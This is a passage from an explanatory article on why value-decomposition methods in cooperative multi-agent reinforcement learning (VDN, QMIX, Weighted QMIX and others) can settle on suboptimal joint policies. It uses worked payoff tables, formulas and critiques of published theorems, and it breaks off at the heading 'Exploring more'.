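# Why QMIX, QPLEX and other value-decomposition methods can learn suboptimal joint policies as teams grow

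## Cooperative learning from a shared reward, and how value decomposition works

Value decomposition is a family of methods for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which a team of agents learns by trial and error to act well together. The agents all receive the same reward. The best-known of these methods are VDN, QMIX and QPLEX. A team trained this way can end up with a joint policy (one rule of behaviour per agent) that no agent can improve by changing its own behaviour alone, even though a better joint policy exists.

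The problem can arise with only two agents. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) describes two hunters who have cornered a dangerous prey, which can badly injure anyone who attacks it alone. The numbers below are illustrative. Each hunter has three actions, and each cell gives the single reward that both receive.

| | Hunter 2 attacks | Hunter 2 waits | Hunter 2 retreats |
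|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 attacks | 10 | −12 | −12 |
| Hunter 1 waits | −12 | 1 | 0 |
| Hunter 1 retreats | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both hunters have learned to wait, which gives the team a reward of 1. If one switches to attacking, the reward falls to −12, and if one retreats, it falls to 0. The team gets the 10 for a joint attack only if both switch at the same time. Because neither hunter can raise the reward by switching alone, (wait, wait) is a Nash equilibrium. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) describes an equilibrium like this as Pareto-dominated, because another joint policy gives every agent more. The climbing game, a standard test that *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) takes from Claus and Boutilier (1998), has the same structure.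 One pair of actions gives a reward of 7, and the reward drops to 6 or less if only one agent changes its action. Another pair gives 11, but the team reaches it only if both agents change.

### The task and its joint actions

Researchers model tasks like this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the world is in a state s, which consists of the positions of the hunters and the prey and how tired the prey is. No hunter sees the full state. Agent i receives a private observation and chooses an action a_i, and the actions of all n agents form the joint action a = (a_1, ..., a_n). The environment then moves to a new state and gives the whole team one reward, r(s, a). The team aims to maximise the expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ..., where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A single observation can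 miss something important, such as prey that has just slipped behind a rock, so an agent's policy usually depends on its history h_i, the record of everything it has observed and done so far.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) notes that some optimal joint policy is always deterministic, so in principle a team loses nothing if each agent takes one fixed action for each history. But finding that policy in the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete, which means roughly that the work can grow doubly exponentially, whereas a single agent that sees the full state can solve its problem in polynomial time. Nobody should expect a practical method to find the best joint policy every time. The hunters' table has only nine cells, though, so computational difficulty doesn't explain why a method would miss the 10 there.

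A team of n agents with k actions each has k^n joint actions, so the number grows exponentially with team size. Two agents with three actions each have 9 joint actions, while eight agents with six actions each have 1,679,616. A table would need an entry for each joint action in every situation. A neural network could have one output per joint action, but most of those outputs would hardly ever receive any training data. Feeding the joint action in as an input avoids the huge output layer, but finding the best joint action then requires running the network on every candidate.

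### Learning values by trial and error

The methods in question all build on Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step the learner observes the reward r and the next state s′ and forms a target: the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. It then moves its estimate a fraction α of the way there:

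Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

If the current estimate is 5, the reward is 0, the best next value is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the target is 9 and the new estimate is 5.4. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network and trains it to shrink the squared gap between estimate and target. An older copy of the network computes the target, so the target does not shift at every update. Because the target includes a maximum over next actions, the learner must find the best action at every training step as well as when it acts. For a team, each of those steps would require a search over k to the power n options.

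A learner that always took the action it valued most would never find out about the others. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which an agent takes its highest-valued action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws one of its k actions at random. In a team, each agent does this independently. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a joint action in which m of the n agents take their greedy choice has probability (1 − ε + ε/k)^m × (ε/k)^(n−m). With two hunters, three actions and ε = 0.1, both act greedily about 87% of the time. If waiting is the greedy choice for both, they attack together once in 900 steps on average.

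The learner stores past steps in a large memory called a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so each step can be used in many updates. This training minimises the average error over the buffer, so common joint actions strongly affect the fit and rare ones have very little effect.

### Training together, acting apart

The simplest way to apply Q-learning to a team is to treat it as one big agent that picks joint actions, but this scales poorly with team size. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) also describes a "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns a useful policy, the second agent's exploration interferes with it and lowers the team reward, and the learner therefore learns to keep the second agent idle. Alternatively, each agent can run its own Q-learning on the shared reward and ignore its teammates.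 But each agent's environment then keeps changing as its teammates learn, so the convergence guarantee of ordinary Q-learning no longer applies.

Most current methods fall between the two and are known as centralised training with decentralised execution. Training happens in a simulator or laboratory, where the algorithm may use the true state and every agent's history and action. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s and says that nobody seems to have defined it formally. He takes centralised training to include the use of any information or coordination available in training but not in execution.

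Value decomposition fits this scheme by learning two things at once. Each agent i has a utility Q_i(h_i, a_i), its own score for each of its actions given its own history. A joint value, Q_tot, combines the utilities of the whole team, and training compares only Q_tot with the shared reward. The agents carry nothing but their utilities into execution, so whatever they choose separately had better agree with what Q_tot ranks highest. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave this requirement its name, individual-global-max or IGM:

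arg max Q_tot(h, a) = ( arg max Q_1(h_1, a_1), ..., arg max Q_n(h_n, a_n) )

Here arg max means the action with the highest value. The greedy joint action is the one in which every agent takes its highest-utility action, and under IGM it also has the highest Q_tot. Several joint actions can tie for the highest Q_tot, and the agents' separate choices may not produce all of them, so Tao and colleagues require only that every combination of individually best actions be among the maximisers of Q_tot.

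IGM guarantees that the agents can find the joint action that maximizes the learned Q_tot, but not that this action is optimal. Böhmer and colleagues combine Amato's point about deterministic policies with this scheme and observe that separate utilities can express at least one optimal joint policy, but that the team may be unable to learn it.

### VDN and QMIX

VDN, short for value-decomposition network, is the method of Sunehag and colleagues. It takes the joint value to be a plain sum:

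Q_tot(h, a) = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + ... + Q_n(h_n, a_n)

Each term depends on only one agent's action, so the sum is largest when every term is largest, and IGM follows. No agent receives its own reward. Instead, the error between Q_tot and its target is backpropagated through the sum and adjusts all the utilities together. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a utility therefore only ranks that agent's actions and does not estimate the return the agent can expect.

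A sum is rigid, however. If hunter 1's utility for attacking is 3 higher than for waiting, then attacking adds 3 to Q_tot whatever hunter 2 does. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, observed that IGM does not require so much. It is enough that Q_tot be monotonic, meaning that raising any agent's utility never lowers Q_tot:

∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

To see why, start from any joint action and replace agent 1's action with its highest-utility one. Q_1 does not fall, so Q_tot does not fall. Do the same for agent 2, and so on through the team. After n replacements the team has arrived at the greedy joint action without Q_tot ever having gone down, so no joint action can have a higher Q_tot. (Monotonicity is sufficient for IGM but not necessary, a gap that QPLEX exploits.)

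QMIX enforces the condition through its architecture. Each agent has a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step and produces the agent's utilities. A mixing network then takes the utilities of the chosen actions and outputs Q_tot. Its weights cannot be negative, though its additive constants can, and the functions between its layers are increasing, so Q_tot never falls when a utility rises. Separate small networks, called hypernetworks, take the state as input and output the mixing weights, using an absolute value to keep them from going negative. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) explains that feeding the state directly into the mixing network alongside the utilities would make Q_tot monotonic in the state too, which nothing requires. The hypernetworks avoid this restriction.

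A toy example with fixed weights shows how QMIX differs from VDN. Suppose that at some point in training hunter 1's utilities are 4 for attacking, 1 for waiting and 0 for retreating, and hunter 2's are 2, 3 and 1. VDN adds the two hunters' utilities. The toy QMIX uses the smallest possible mixing network, which adds the utilities with weights of 1, subtracts 5, and passes the result x through the exponential linear unit, the function QMIX uses between its layers. This function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative x into eˣ − 1, which never drops below −1. Each cell shows Q_tot under VDN and then under the toy QMIX.

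| | Hunter 2 attacks (2) | Hunter 2 waits (3) | Hunter 2 retreats (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 attacks (4) | 6; 1.00 | 7; 2.00 | 5; 0.00 |
| Hunter 1 waits (1) | 3; −0.86 | 4; −0.63 | 2; −0.95 |
| Hunter 1 retreats (0) | 2; −0.95 | 3; −0.86 | 1; −0.98 |

Under VDN, Q_tot falls by 3 in every column when hunter 1 switches from attacking to waiting. Under QMIX, the same switch lowers Q_tot by 2.63 if hunter 2 waits but by only 0.95 if hunter 2 retreats, so the size of one agent's effect can depend on what the other does. Hunter 1's actions still rank attack, wait, retreat in every column, and this order would stay the same for any non-negative weights, apart from ties.

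Both methods pick the same cell, (attack, wait), and each hunter finds his part of it separately by taking the largest of his own three values. IGM holds exactly, but the pair's payoff of −12 is one of the worst in the table. Further training will lower Q_tot for that cell, and the team's next choice will depend on which reward patterns the sum or the mixing network can fit.

Under IGM, each agent can find its part of the best joint action by scanning only its own k actions, so the team makes n times k comparisons instead of k to the power n. The saving is small for the hunters, who make six comparisons instead of nine. It is much larger in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a testbed of small StarCraft II battles built by Rashid and colleagues. Each of the 2 to 27 allied units is a separate agent with a limited field of view, and together they fight an army controlled by the game's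 scripted AI. In the largest battle, 27 marines face 30, and each marine has up to 36 actions (four moves, stopping, a null action for dead units, and an attack on each enemy). That makes up to about 10^42 joint actions, but only 972 utilities to compare. The saving applies both when the team acts and when it computes the maximum in the training target. The mixing network is not needed after training, so the agents keep only their own networks.

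### Actor-critic methods

The main alternative to value decomposition is the actor-critic method, which learns each agent's policy directly instead of deriving it from a value function. The policy is a network (the actor) that outputs a probability for each action, and a learned value function (the critic) is used only to guide training. After each step, the difference between the outcome and the critic's prediction is δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h). The update makes the action just taken more probable if δ is positive and less probable if it is negative. A centralised critic can take all the agents' histories or the true state as input, because it is not used at execution. MAPPO uses a centralised critic and clips each update to limit how far a policy can change. IPPO uses the same clipped update but gives each agent a critic that takes only that agent's history as input. Neither method needs to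 maximise a joint value over joint actions, so IGM does not restrict the critic's form. However, the convergence guarantees that Amato cites for policy-gradient methods with a centralised critic are only for reaching a local optimum, and (wait, wait) is a local optimum.

The two families also tend to differ in the data they learn from. MAPPO and IPPO are on-policy, so they learn from steps the current policies have just taken, then collect new ones. VDN and QMIX are off-policy, so they learn from a replay buffer of steps taken by many earlier versions of the agents, and they can use each step in many updates. Off-policy learning usually needs fewer steps in the environment, while on-policy learning avoids training on behaviour the team has since abandoned. MADDPG, an early actor-critic method with a centralised critic, is an exception because it learns from a replay buffer.

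## What VDN and QMIX cannot represent

Attacking is hunter 1's best choice if hunter 2 attacks (10 against −12) and his worst if hunter 2 waits, so no single ranking of hunter 1's actions is right in both cases. Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, call such payoffs non-monotonic. Under their definition, a joint value is non-monotonic if, for some agent, there are two combinations of teammates' actions for which no single ranking of that agent's actions is right. Actions of equal value may be ranked in either order, so a tie alone does not make a payoff non-monotonic.

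VDN and QMIX give each agent one utility per action for a given history, and therefore one ranking of its actions. Neither method can represent non-monotonic payoffs, in which an agent's ranking of its actions depends on what its teammates do.

VDN also misses some payoffs that QMIX can represent. Suppose two agents earn 1 if both press a button and 0 otherwise. Pressing never lowers the reward, so the payoffs are monotonic and QMIX can fit them exactly. VDN's sum cannot, because pressing would have to add 1 when the teammate presses and 0 when the teammate does not. The closest sum gives 0.75 if both press, 0.25 if one does and −0.25 if neither does. VDN's agents would still press, because a poor fit does harm only when it changes which joint action has the highest value.

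### A payoff table that QMIX gets wrong

Mahajan and colleagues trained QMIX on a one-step game with two agents and three actions each, with all nine joint actions appearing equally often in the data. Each cell below shows the true payoff, then the Q_tot that QMIX learned.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 10.4; 6.08 | 0; 6.08 | 10; 8.95 |
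| Agent 1 plays B | 0; 6.00 | 10; 5.99 | 10; 8.87 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 10; 8.99 | 10; 8.99 | 10; 11.87 |

The payoffs are non-monotonic because the better action between A and B is whichever one the teammate plays. QMIX assigns its highest value, 11.87, to (C, C), whose payoff is 10. It learns a value of 6.08 for both the best pair, (A, A), and (A, B), whose payoff is 0. The team loses only 0.4 here, but a theorem in the same paper covers larger losses and larger teams.

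C does well because its reward is 10 whatever the other agent does. The arithmetic is easiest to see in VDN. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) derives VDN's solution in closed form, assuming that the agents chose their actions independently when collecting the data and that each observation reveals the underlying state. An action's utility is then its average target over the teammates' actions in the data, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking. In this game the averages are 6.8 for A, 6.67 for B and 10 for C, so VDN also picks (C, C).

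Better training or a larger network could fit this table more closely, but QMIX would still not choose (A, A). Its learned values have a total squared error of 115.6, compared with 114.7 for VDN's best sum and 66.8 for the closest monotonic table. The closest monotonic table assigns 10.1 to (A, A), (A, C), (C, A) and (C, C), 10 to (B, C) and (C, B), and 3.33 to the other three pairs. (A, A) ties for the highest Q_tot, but the greedy joint action is still (C, C). When the teammate plays B, C has a value of 10 and A only 3.33, so C must have the higher utility. The payoff for (A, A) would have to be about 18.4 before (A, A) came first in the closest monotonic table. Extra layers and units cannot change this, because VDN's output remains a sum and QMIX's mixing weights remain non-negative.

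The loss can also persist over a longer task. Mahajan and colleagues built a ten-step game whose first step has non-monotonic payoffs and whose best policy earns 13. Over 20 random initialisations, QMIX's median return plateaued at 10. Their method, MAVEN, reached 13. It keeps the monotonic mixing network but gives all the agents the same random signal at the start of each episode, so that the team explores consistently throughout the episode.

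### Learning as a projection

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, split each QMIX update into two steps. The learner first computes a target for every joint action. It then projects these targets onto the set of monotonic functions by looking for the function with the smallest total squared distance from them.

Their analysis uses an idealised QMIX in which every joint action has a target and equal weight, the mixing function can be any monotonic function, and the minimisation is exact. Any remaining mistake therefore cannot come from poor exploration, limited computing power or small networks. In a one-step game, the targets are the true payoffs.

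The closest monotonic function may not be unique. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions, and the team earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Two monotonic tables are then equally close to the payoffs. Each assigns 1 to one of the matching pairs and 1/3 to the other three cells. Both lead to a payoff of 1, so the ambiguity does no harm in this game. But it does mean that repeated updates are not guaranteed to converge to a single answer.

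Rashid and colleagues also give an example meant to show the projection picking the wrong action, but their projected table is not the closest monotonic one. The payoff is 8 for (A, A), −12 when exactly one agent plays A, and 0 otherwise. Their table has −12 throughout A's row and column and 0 elsewhere, so (A, A) gets the same value as a failed attempt. Its squared error is 400, all from (A, A). A table with 8 for (A, A) and −6 everywhere else is also monotonic, has a squared error of 288, and gives (A, A) the highest value.

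The general claim still holds, because a small change to the payoffs produces a true counterexample. Tao and colleagues use a table that differs only in its payoffs of 3 for (B, B) and 5 for (C, C). Each cell below shows the payoff, the closest monotonic value, and the closest monotonic value if (A, A) has to rank first.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
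| Agent 1 plays A | 8; −8; 8 | −12; −8; −5 | −12; −8; −5 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12; −8; −5 | 3; 1; −5 | 0; 1; −5 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −12; −8; −5 | 0; 1; −5 | 5; 5; −5 |

The closest table that QMIX can represent has a mean squared error of 36.22 and leads the team to choose (C, C), which has a payoff of 5. Ranking (A, A) first raises the error to 45.56. If A has the highest utility, then (A, B) must have at least as high a value as (B, B), although their true payoffs are −12 and 3. Similar conflicts occur throughout the table, so the best fit that ranks (A, A) first assigns the other eight pairs their average payoff of −5. The projection underestimates (A, A) because doing so adds less error than distorting the other eight values this much.

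Real training instead weights each joint action by how often it appears in the replay buffer, and this can change which action the closest monotonic table ranks first. With equal weights, the closest table for the hunters' payoffs ranks attacking first, with a squared error of 300.9, compared with 387.2 for the best table that ranks waiting first. But if both hunters currently prefer to wait and explore with ε = 0.1, they attack together only once in 900 steps. The best table that ranks waiting first then has an expected squared error of about 0.53, compared with about 10.1 for the best one that ranks attacking first, so training on the hunters' own data reinforces their preference for waiting.

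The same effect can protect a good joint policy. Wang and colleagues prove that if VDN learns from its own ε-greedy behaviour and ε is small enough, at least one set of values with an optimal greedy joint action is left unchanged by training. A team that starts close to those values will stay there. The theorem does not guarantee that a team starting elsewhere will reach them, and the hunters who wait would not. If the data are uniformly random instead, VDN's values can grow without limit, as Wang and colleagues show with a task that has two agents, two states and two actions.

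Because the data determine the weights, exploring differently is one possible remedy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose an optimistic version of ε-greedy exploration to correct monotonic methods' underestimates of optimal actions. Rashid and colleagues instead changed the weights directly.

### Weighting the loss towards good joint actions

The idea behind Weighted QMIX is that a team needs an accurate value only for its best joint action. The values of other joint actions can be wrong as long as they are lower than that one. In the idealised version, which Rashid and colleagues call central weighting, the squared error for the best joint action has weight 1 and every other squared error has a smaller weight α.

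With α = 0.1, the weighting makes the projection pick the right pair, (A, A), on the table from Tao and colleagues. The best table that ranks (A, A) first has a weighted error of 41, and any table that ranks another pair first has a weighted error of about 58.7 or more.

Rashid and colleagues offer a proof that some positive α always works. If the best joint action comes first, its own error can be zero, and the total is at most α times the number of joint actions times the square of the payoff range. If another joint action comes first, they argue, the error is at least Δ², where Δ is the gap between the best payoff and the next best. An α below

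Δ² / (range² × k^n)

therefore makes the right choice cheaper. For the table above, Δ is 3, the range is 20 and there are nine joint actions, so the bound is 0.0025. With the same gap and range but eight agents and six actions each, it is about 0.00000001. The bound is cautious, as the success of α = 0.1 shows, but it shrinks exponentially with team size. Very small weights also cause trouble in practice. Rashid and colleagues found that performance on SMAC fell considerably when α was too low, and they settled on 0.5 and 0.75 there.

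The idealised rule requires knowing the best joint action, which is what the team is trying to learn. The practical versions therefore train a second network, Q̂*, with no monotonicity constraint. Q_tot proposes a greedy joint action and Q̂* estimates its value, which also goes into the training targets. The two versions differ in when a sampled joint action gets full weight:

- CW-QMIX (centrally weighted) uses weight 1 if the joint action is the current greedy one, or if its target is higher than the value Q̂* assigns to the greedy one. Otherwise it uses α.
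- OW-QMIX (optimistically weighted) uses weight 1 if Q_tot is lower than the target, and α otherwise.

Rashid and colleagues tested both weighted versions of QMIX on a predator-prey task with eight agents. Catching a prey takes two agents, and the team loses 2 points when an agent tries alone. QMIX never learned a policy with a positive return, and neither did QPLEX or two actor-critic methods, MADDPG and MASAC. Both weighted versions solved the task, and faster than QTRAN. The method failed without either the weighting or the second network, so the improvement needs both.

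The results on SMAC were more mixed. In a battle with 24 allied units, QMIX failed after a long exploration phase, but both weighted versions succeeded. On another map, corridor, the weighted versions did worse than QMIX until the researchers changed the architecture of Q̂*. Tao and colleagues later varied the penalty in the eight-agent predator-prey task from 0 to 5 points and found that Weighted QMIX performed adequately only when the penalty was moderate.

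Tao and colleagues also found a gap in the theory. They give a payoff table, with a best payoff of 4, in which central weighting cannot keep the best joint action at any α. Even if training starts with that action as the greedy one, the next projection moves away from it. The gap arises because the proof by Rashid and colleagues assumes that if the best joint action is not the greedy one, its Q_tot must be strictly lower than the greedy action's. But Q_tot can have several equal maxima, and the agents' utilities may select only one of them.

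The payoff table from MAVEN has the same property. A monotonic table can assign 10.4 to (A, A), (A, C), (C, A) and (C, C), 10 to (B, C) and (C, B), and 3.33 to the remaining three pairs. This table fits (A, A), the only cell with full weight, exactly, and the other cells add 67.1α to the error. The best table that makes (A, A) greedy also fits that cell exactly, but its other cells add 120α. Because α multiplies both totals, no choice of α reverses the comparison. C still has the highest utility, and the team plays (C, C).

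Amato states a broader guarantee, that some weighting always lets the agents recover the optimal policy. The counterexample does not refute this version, because central weighting gives all the other joint actions the same weight. On the MAVEN table, a weighting that almost ignored the two joint actions with reward 0 would rank (A, A) first. But a learner would have to know in advance which joint actions to ignore, and neither practical rule provides that information.

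### Dropping the non-negative constraint

Another response is to remove the monotonicity constraint from the mixing network and let Q_tot be any function of the utilities. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) keeps QMIX's architecture but allows negative weights. The network can then fit any payoff table, but its structure no longer enforces IGM.

Hu and colleagues argue that nearly greedy behaviour restores IGM during training. They analyse a single-state game with fixed, known payoffs and one best joint action. They replace ε-greedy exploration with a softmax policy, in which agents choose higher-utility actions more often, to a degree set by a temperature τ. They also assume that each agent has a unique greedy action, that the mixing function is not degenerate near the solutions, and that τ is small enough for greedy actions to dominate. They model training as a continuous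 flow that moves the utilities in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

They note that under uniformly random behaviour, infinitely many settings of the utilities fit the payoffs perfectly, including some that violate IGM. According to their main theorems, under nearly greedy behaviour the perfect fits that satisfy IGM are stable, while those that violate it are saddle points. At a saddle point the loss has zero gradient but falls in some direction, so a small disturbance would move training away from these solutions.

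The theorem about saddle points cannot be right as stated. The loss is a probability-weighted sum of squared errors, so it is never negative. A perfect fit has zero loss, so it is a global minimum and cannot be a saddle point, whether or not it satisfies IGM.

Suppose each hunter has a utility of 1 for waiting, 0 for attacking and −1 for retreating. An unconstrained mixing network can map these utilities to the exact payoffs, including 10 for a joint attack, where both utilities are 0. Every prediction is then correct, so there is no error to learn from, even when both hunters attack. Each hunter still takes his highest-utility action, so both wait and receive a reward of 1.

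In experiments, an unconstrained network found the best joint action, though the proof does not guarantee this. Hu and colleagues trained on two games with two agents and three actions each. The first gives a reward of 12 for (A, A), −12 if only one agent plays A, and 0 otherwise. The second gives 12 for (A, A), 10 if either agent plays C, and 0 otherwise. With ε-greedy exploration, the unconstrained network recovered both payoff tables and gave A the highest utility for both agents. QMIX settled on pairs with reward 0 in the first game and on (C, C), with reward 10, in the second. Exploration also matters, as Hu and colleagues report that QMIX fails on such games with or without the constraint when exploration is uniformly random.

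For larger tasks, they made two further changes. Without IGM, the agents' separate choices may not maximise Q_tot, so the maximum in the usual training target is unreliable. They replaced it with the value of the next joint action the team actually took, averaged over several time horizons. They also added a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

They compared this combined method with QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three SMAC battles and three tasks from Google Research Football, a simulated football environment. They ran each method five times for 10 million steps. The combined method had the highest win rates on the SMAC maps and, after a slow start, on the football tasks. Hu and colleagues attribute the slow start to training that stays near saddle points for a while before escaping, but this explanation depends on the faulty theorem.

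The method changes the constraint, the training target and the exploration bonus together, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from dropping the constraint. The SMAC teams have three to eight units, and no experiment varies the number of agents within a task.

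## Why coordinated actions look worse as the team grows

When the hunters try all nine pairs of actions equally often, attacking earns hunter 1 an average of −4.67, retreating −4 and waiting −3.67. Attacking has the lowest average even though it is part of the best pair, because two of hunter 2's three actions lead to injury when hunter 1 attacks. Relative overgeneralisation is the mistake of undervaluing an action because the agent mostly tried it while its teammates were doing something that did not fit it. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) describes this as agents settling on a worse Nash equilibrium because each agent's part in it does better against arbitrary behaviour by the others.

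The problem predates neural value decomposition. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2005) observed in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* that an agent's view of the joint search space depends on its teammates' current choices. Their remedy, lenience, lets an agent overlook low rewards that its teammates' poor choices may have caused. But low rewards can also come from chance, and an agent that ignores all of them will overrate actions with erratic rewards. Wei and Luke (2016) designed the lenient algorithm in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* to handle random rewards as well.

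Whether a good action looks bad depends on how often the teammate plays its part. Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *UneVEn*, work out the threshold for two agents standing next to a prey. Each can try to catch it or move left or right. A joint catch earns r and a lone attempt costs p. Early in training, catching looks worse than moving if

r < p (1/π − 2),

where π is the probability that the teammate tries to catch, and a constant that depends mainly on later rewards is left out. If the teammate picks its three actions at random, π is 1/3 and the catch looks worse whenever the penalty exceeds the reward. If the teammate tries to catch more than half the time, no penalty is large enough to hide the joint catch.

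### The formula behind VDN's utilities

In VDN the averaging is exact. Where every agent sees the state, the closed form that Wang and colleagues derive for a single update is

Q_i(a_i) = E[ y(a_i, a_−i) ] − ((n − 1)/n) E[ y(a) ] + w_i

Here y is the training target and a_−i stands for the teammates' actions. The first expectation holds agent i's action fixed and averages over the teammates' actions in the data. The second averages over all joint actions in the data. The w_i are constants that sum to zero across the team, so they cancel in Q_tot.

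Only the first term differs between an agent's actions, so it alone determines their ranking. The second term subtracts (n − 1)/n of the team's average target from each utility, so that the n utilities together count that average once instead of n times.

With uniformly random data, the formula gives each hunter a utility of −2.61 for attacking, −1.61 for waiting and −1.94 for retreating. VDN therefore values the joint attack at −5.22 and joint waiting at −3.22, when the actual rewards are 10 and 1, so both hunters wait. Attacking ranks first in the closest monotonic table for the same data, so a method with QMIX's flexibility can resist relative overgeneralisation for longer than VDN.

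Wang and colleagues compare the formula with COMA, an actor-critic method that credits an agent with the difference between the team's value and what the team would have got on average had that agent acted otherwise. If every joint action earned 1, COMA would credit each agent with 0, while VDN would credit each of the n agents with 1/n, which adds up to the correct total. This difference hardly matters to a method that only has to rank actions, but it matters to Q-learning, which uses its value estimates to compute its own targets.

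Wang and colleagues argue that a general formula is unlikely to exist without their assumptions of independent choices and revealing observations, because such a formula would also solve a broad class of least-squares problems with no known closed-form solution.

### The same game with more agents

This example is calculated from the formula, not taken from a published experiment. Each of n agents chooses A or B once. If everyone chooses A, the team earns G. Otherwise, it loses c for every agent that chose A, so it earns 0 if everyone chooses B.

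Suppose each teammate plays A with probability q, independently of the others. When agent i switches from B to A, the team usually loses another c. The exception is when all n − 1 teammates are already playing A, which happens with probability q^(n−1). The reward then rises from −c(n − 1) to G. Averaging the two cases, A beats B in VDN's ranking only if

q^(n−1) (G + cn) > c

Suppose G is 10, c is 1 and the agents start by choosing at random, so q is 1/2. The table gives the left side of this inequality, which must exceed 1 for VDN to prefer A. The last two columns are for the idealised QMIX of the previous section, which weights all joint actions equally. They give the total squared error of the closest monotonic table that ranks A first for every agent and of the closest one that ranks B first.

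| Agents | Joint actions | VDN: left side at q = 1/2 | Monotonic, A first: error | Monotonic, B first: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6.00 | 1 | 86 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.75 | 12 | 142 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.94 | 34 | 170 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.27 | 212 | 230 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.14 | 496 | 262 |

With four agents, VDN picks A for everyone and the team earns 10, but with five it picks B for everyone and the team earns 0. The extra agent slightly raises the benefit of choosing A when all teammates choose it, from 14 to 15, but halves the chance that they all do.

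The idealised QMIX ranks A first with up to seven agents and B first with eight. A table that ranks A first can give the all-A joint action its exact value of 10. But the other payoffs fall with each additional agent on A, and the table's values cannot, so its best fit gives all the other joint actions a single average value. The resulting error grows as each additional agent doubles the number of joint actions. A table that ranks B first fits nearly all the payoffs but badly underestimates all-A, which it values at −5.8 with eight agents. With seven or eight agents, monotonic tables in which some agents rank A first and others B fit worse than the better of these two.

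Data do not stay random for long. Mahajan and colleagues, for example, lower ε from 1 to 0.05 or less over the first 50,000 steps on SMAC. With two actions and ε = 0.1, an agent plays its greedy action 95% of the time. If B is greedy for everyone, q is 0.05. The left side of VDN's inequality is then 0.6 with two agents and much less with more, so the next update ranks B first again. If A is greedy for everyone, q is 0.95. The left side is 11.4 with two agents and 12.6 with ten, so the update ranks A first again. Both all-A and all-B are therefore stable points, and in this game the initial random phase determines which one the team reaches. A VDN team of five ends up with a reward of 0, although it would have kept the reward of 10 if it had started at all-A.

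The good stable point also requires a smaller ε in larger teams. At ε = 0.1, VDN can stay at all-A with up to 90 agents but not with 91. With 27 agents, it needs ε below about 0.26. Wang and colleagues guarantee a stable point at the best joint policy only if ε is small enough, and in this game that limit falls as the team grows.

The exponent n − 1 counts the teammates whose cooperation the reward requires, which is the rest of the team only because this game requires everyone. Suppose instead that eight agents are split into four pairs, each pair plays the two-agent version, and the rewards are added. Agent i's comparison is then the same as with two agents, because the other three pairs contribute the same average to A and to B. At q = 1/2 the left side is 6, and it would still be 6 with forty pairs. Extra agents hurt VDN's ranking here only when the same coordinated action requires them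 too.

Extra actions make the problem worse in a similar way. If the agents also have an action C with the same effect as B, random play starts at q = 1/3, and VDN stops selecting A at four agents instead of five.

### A published bound for larger teams

Mahajan and colleagues prove a result for n agents with at least three actions each. With three actions, their game pays R + δ if everyone plays A, 0 if exactly one agent plays B and the rest play A, and R for everything else. The two-agent payoff table from MAVEN in the previous section is the case with R = 10 and δ = 0.4. Their theorem states that, if the data cover all joint actions equally, QMIX settles for R and misses the gain δ whenever

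δ ≤ R ( √( a(b + 1) / (a + b) ) − 1 )

where b is the number of joint actions that pay 0 and a is the number that pay R. With three actions, b equals n and a equals 3ⁿ − n − 1. The largest gain that QMIX is supposed to miss is then 0.5R with two agents, 1.2R with four and about 2.3R with ten.

The proof does not support the scaling law these figures suggest, because it considers only monotonic tables that use one value for all-A, one for the joint actions that pay 0 and one for the rest. For the two-agent table, the best fit of this kind has an error of 72.1, while the closest monotonic table of any kind, given in the previous section, has an error of 66.8. The proof also overestimates the error needed to make A the greedy action, which is 120 rather than 150. QMIX still chooses (C, C) in this case, but the two overestimates shift the bound in opposite directions, so for larger teams it could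 be too high or too low.

### Exploring more

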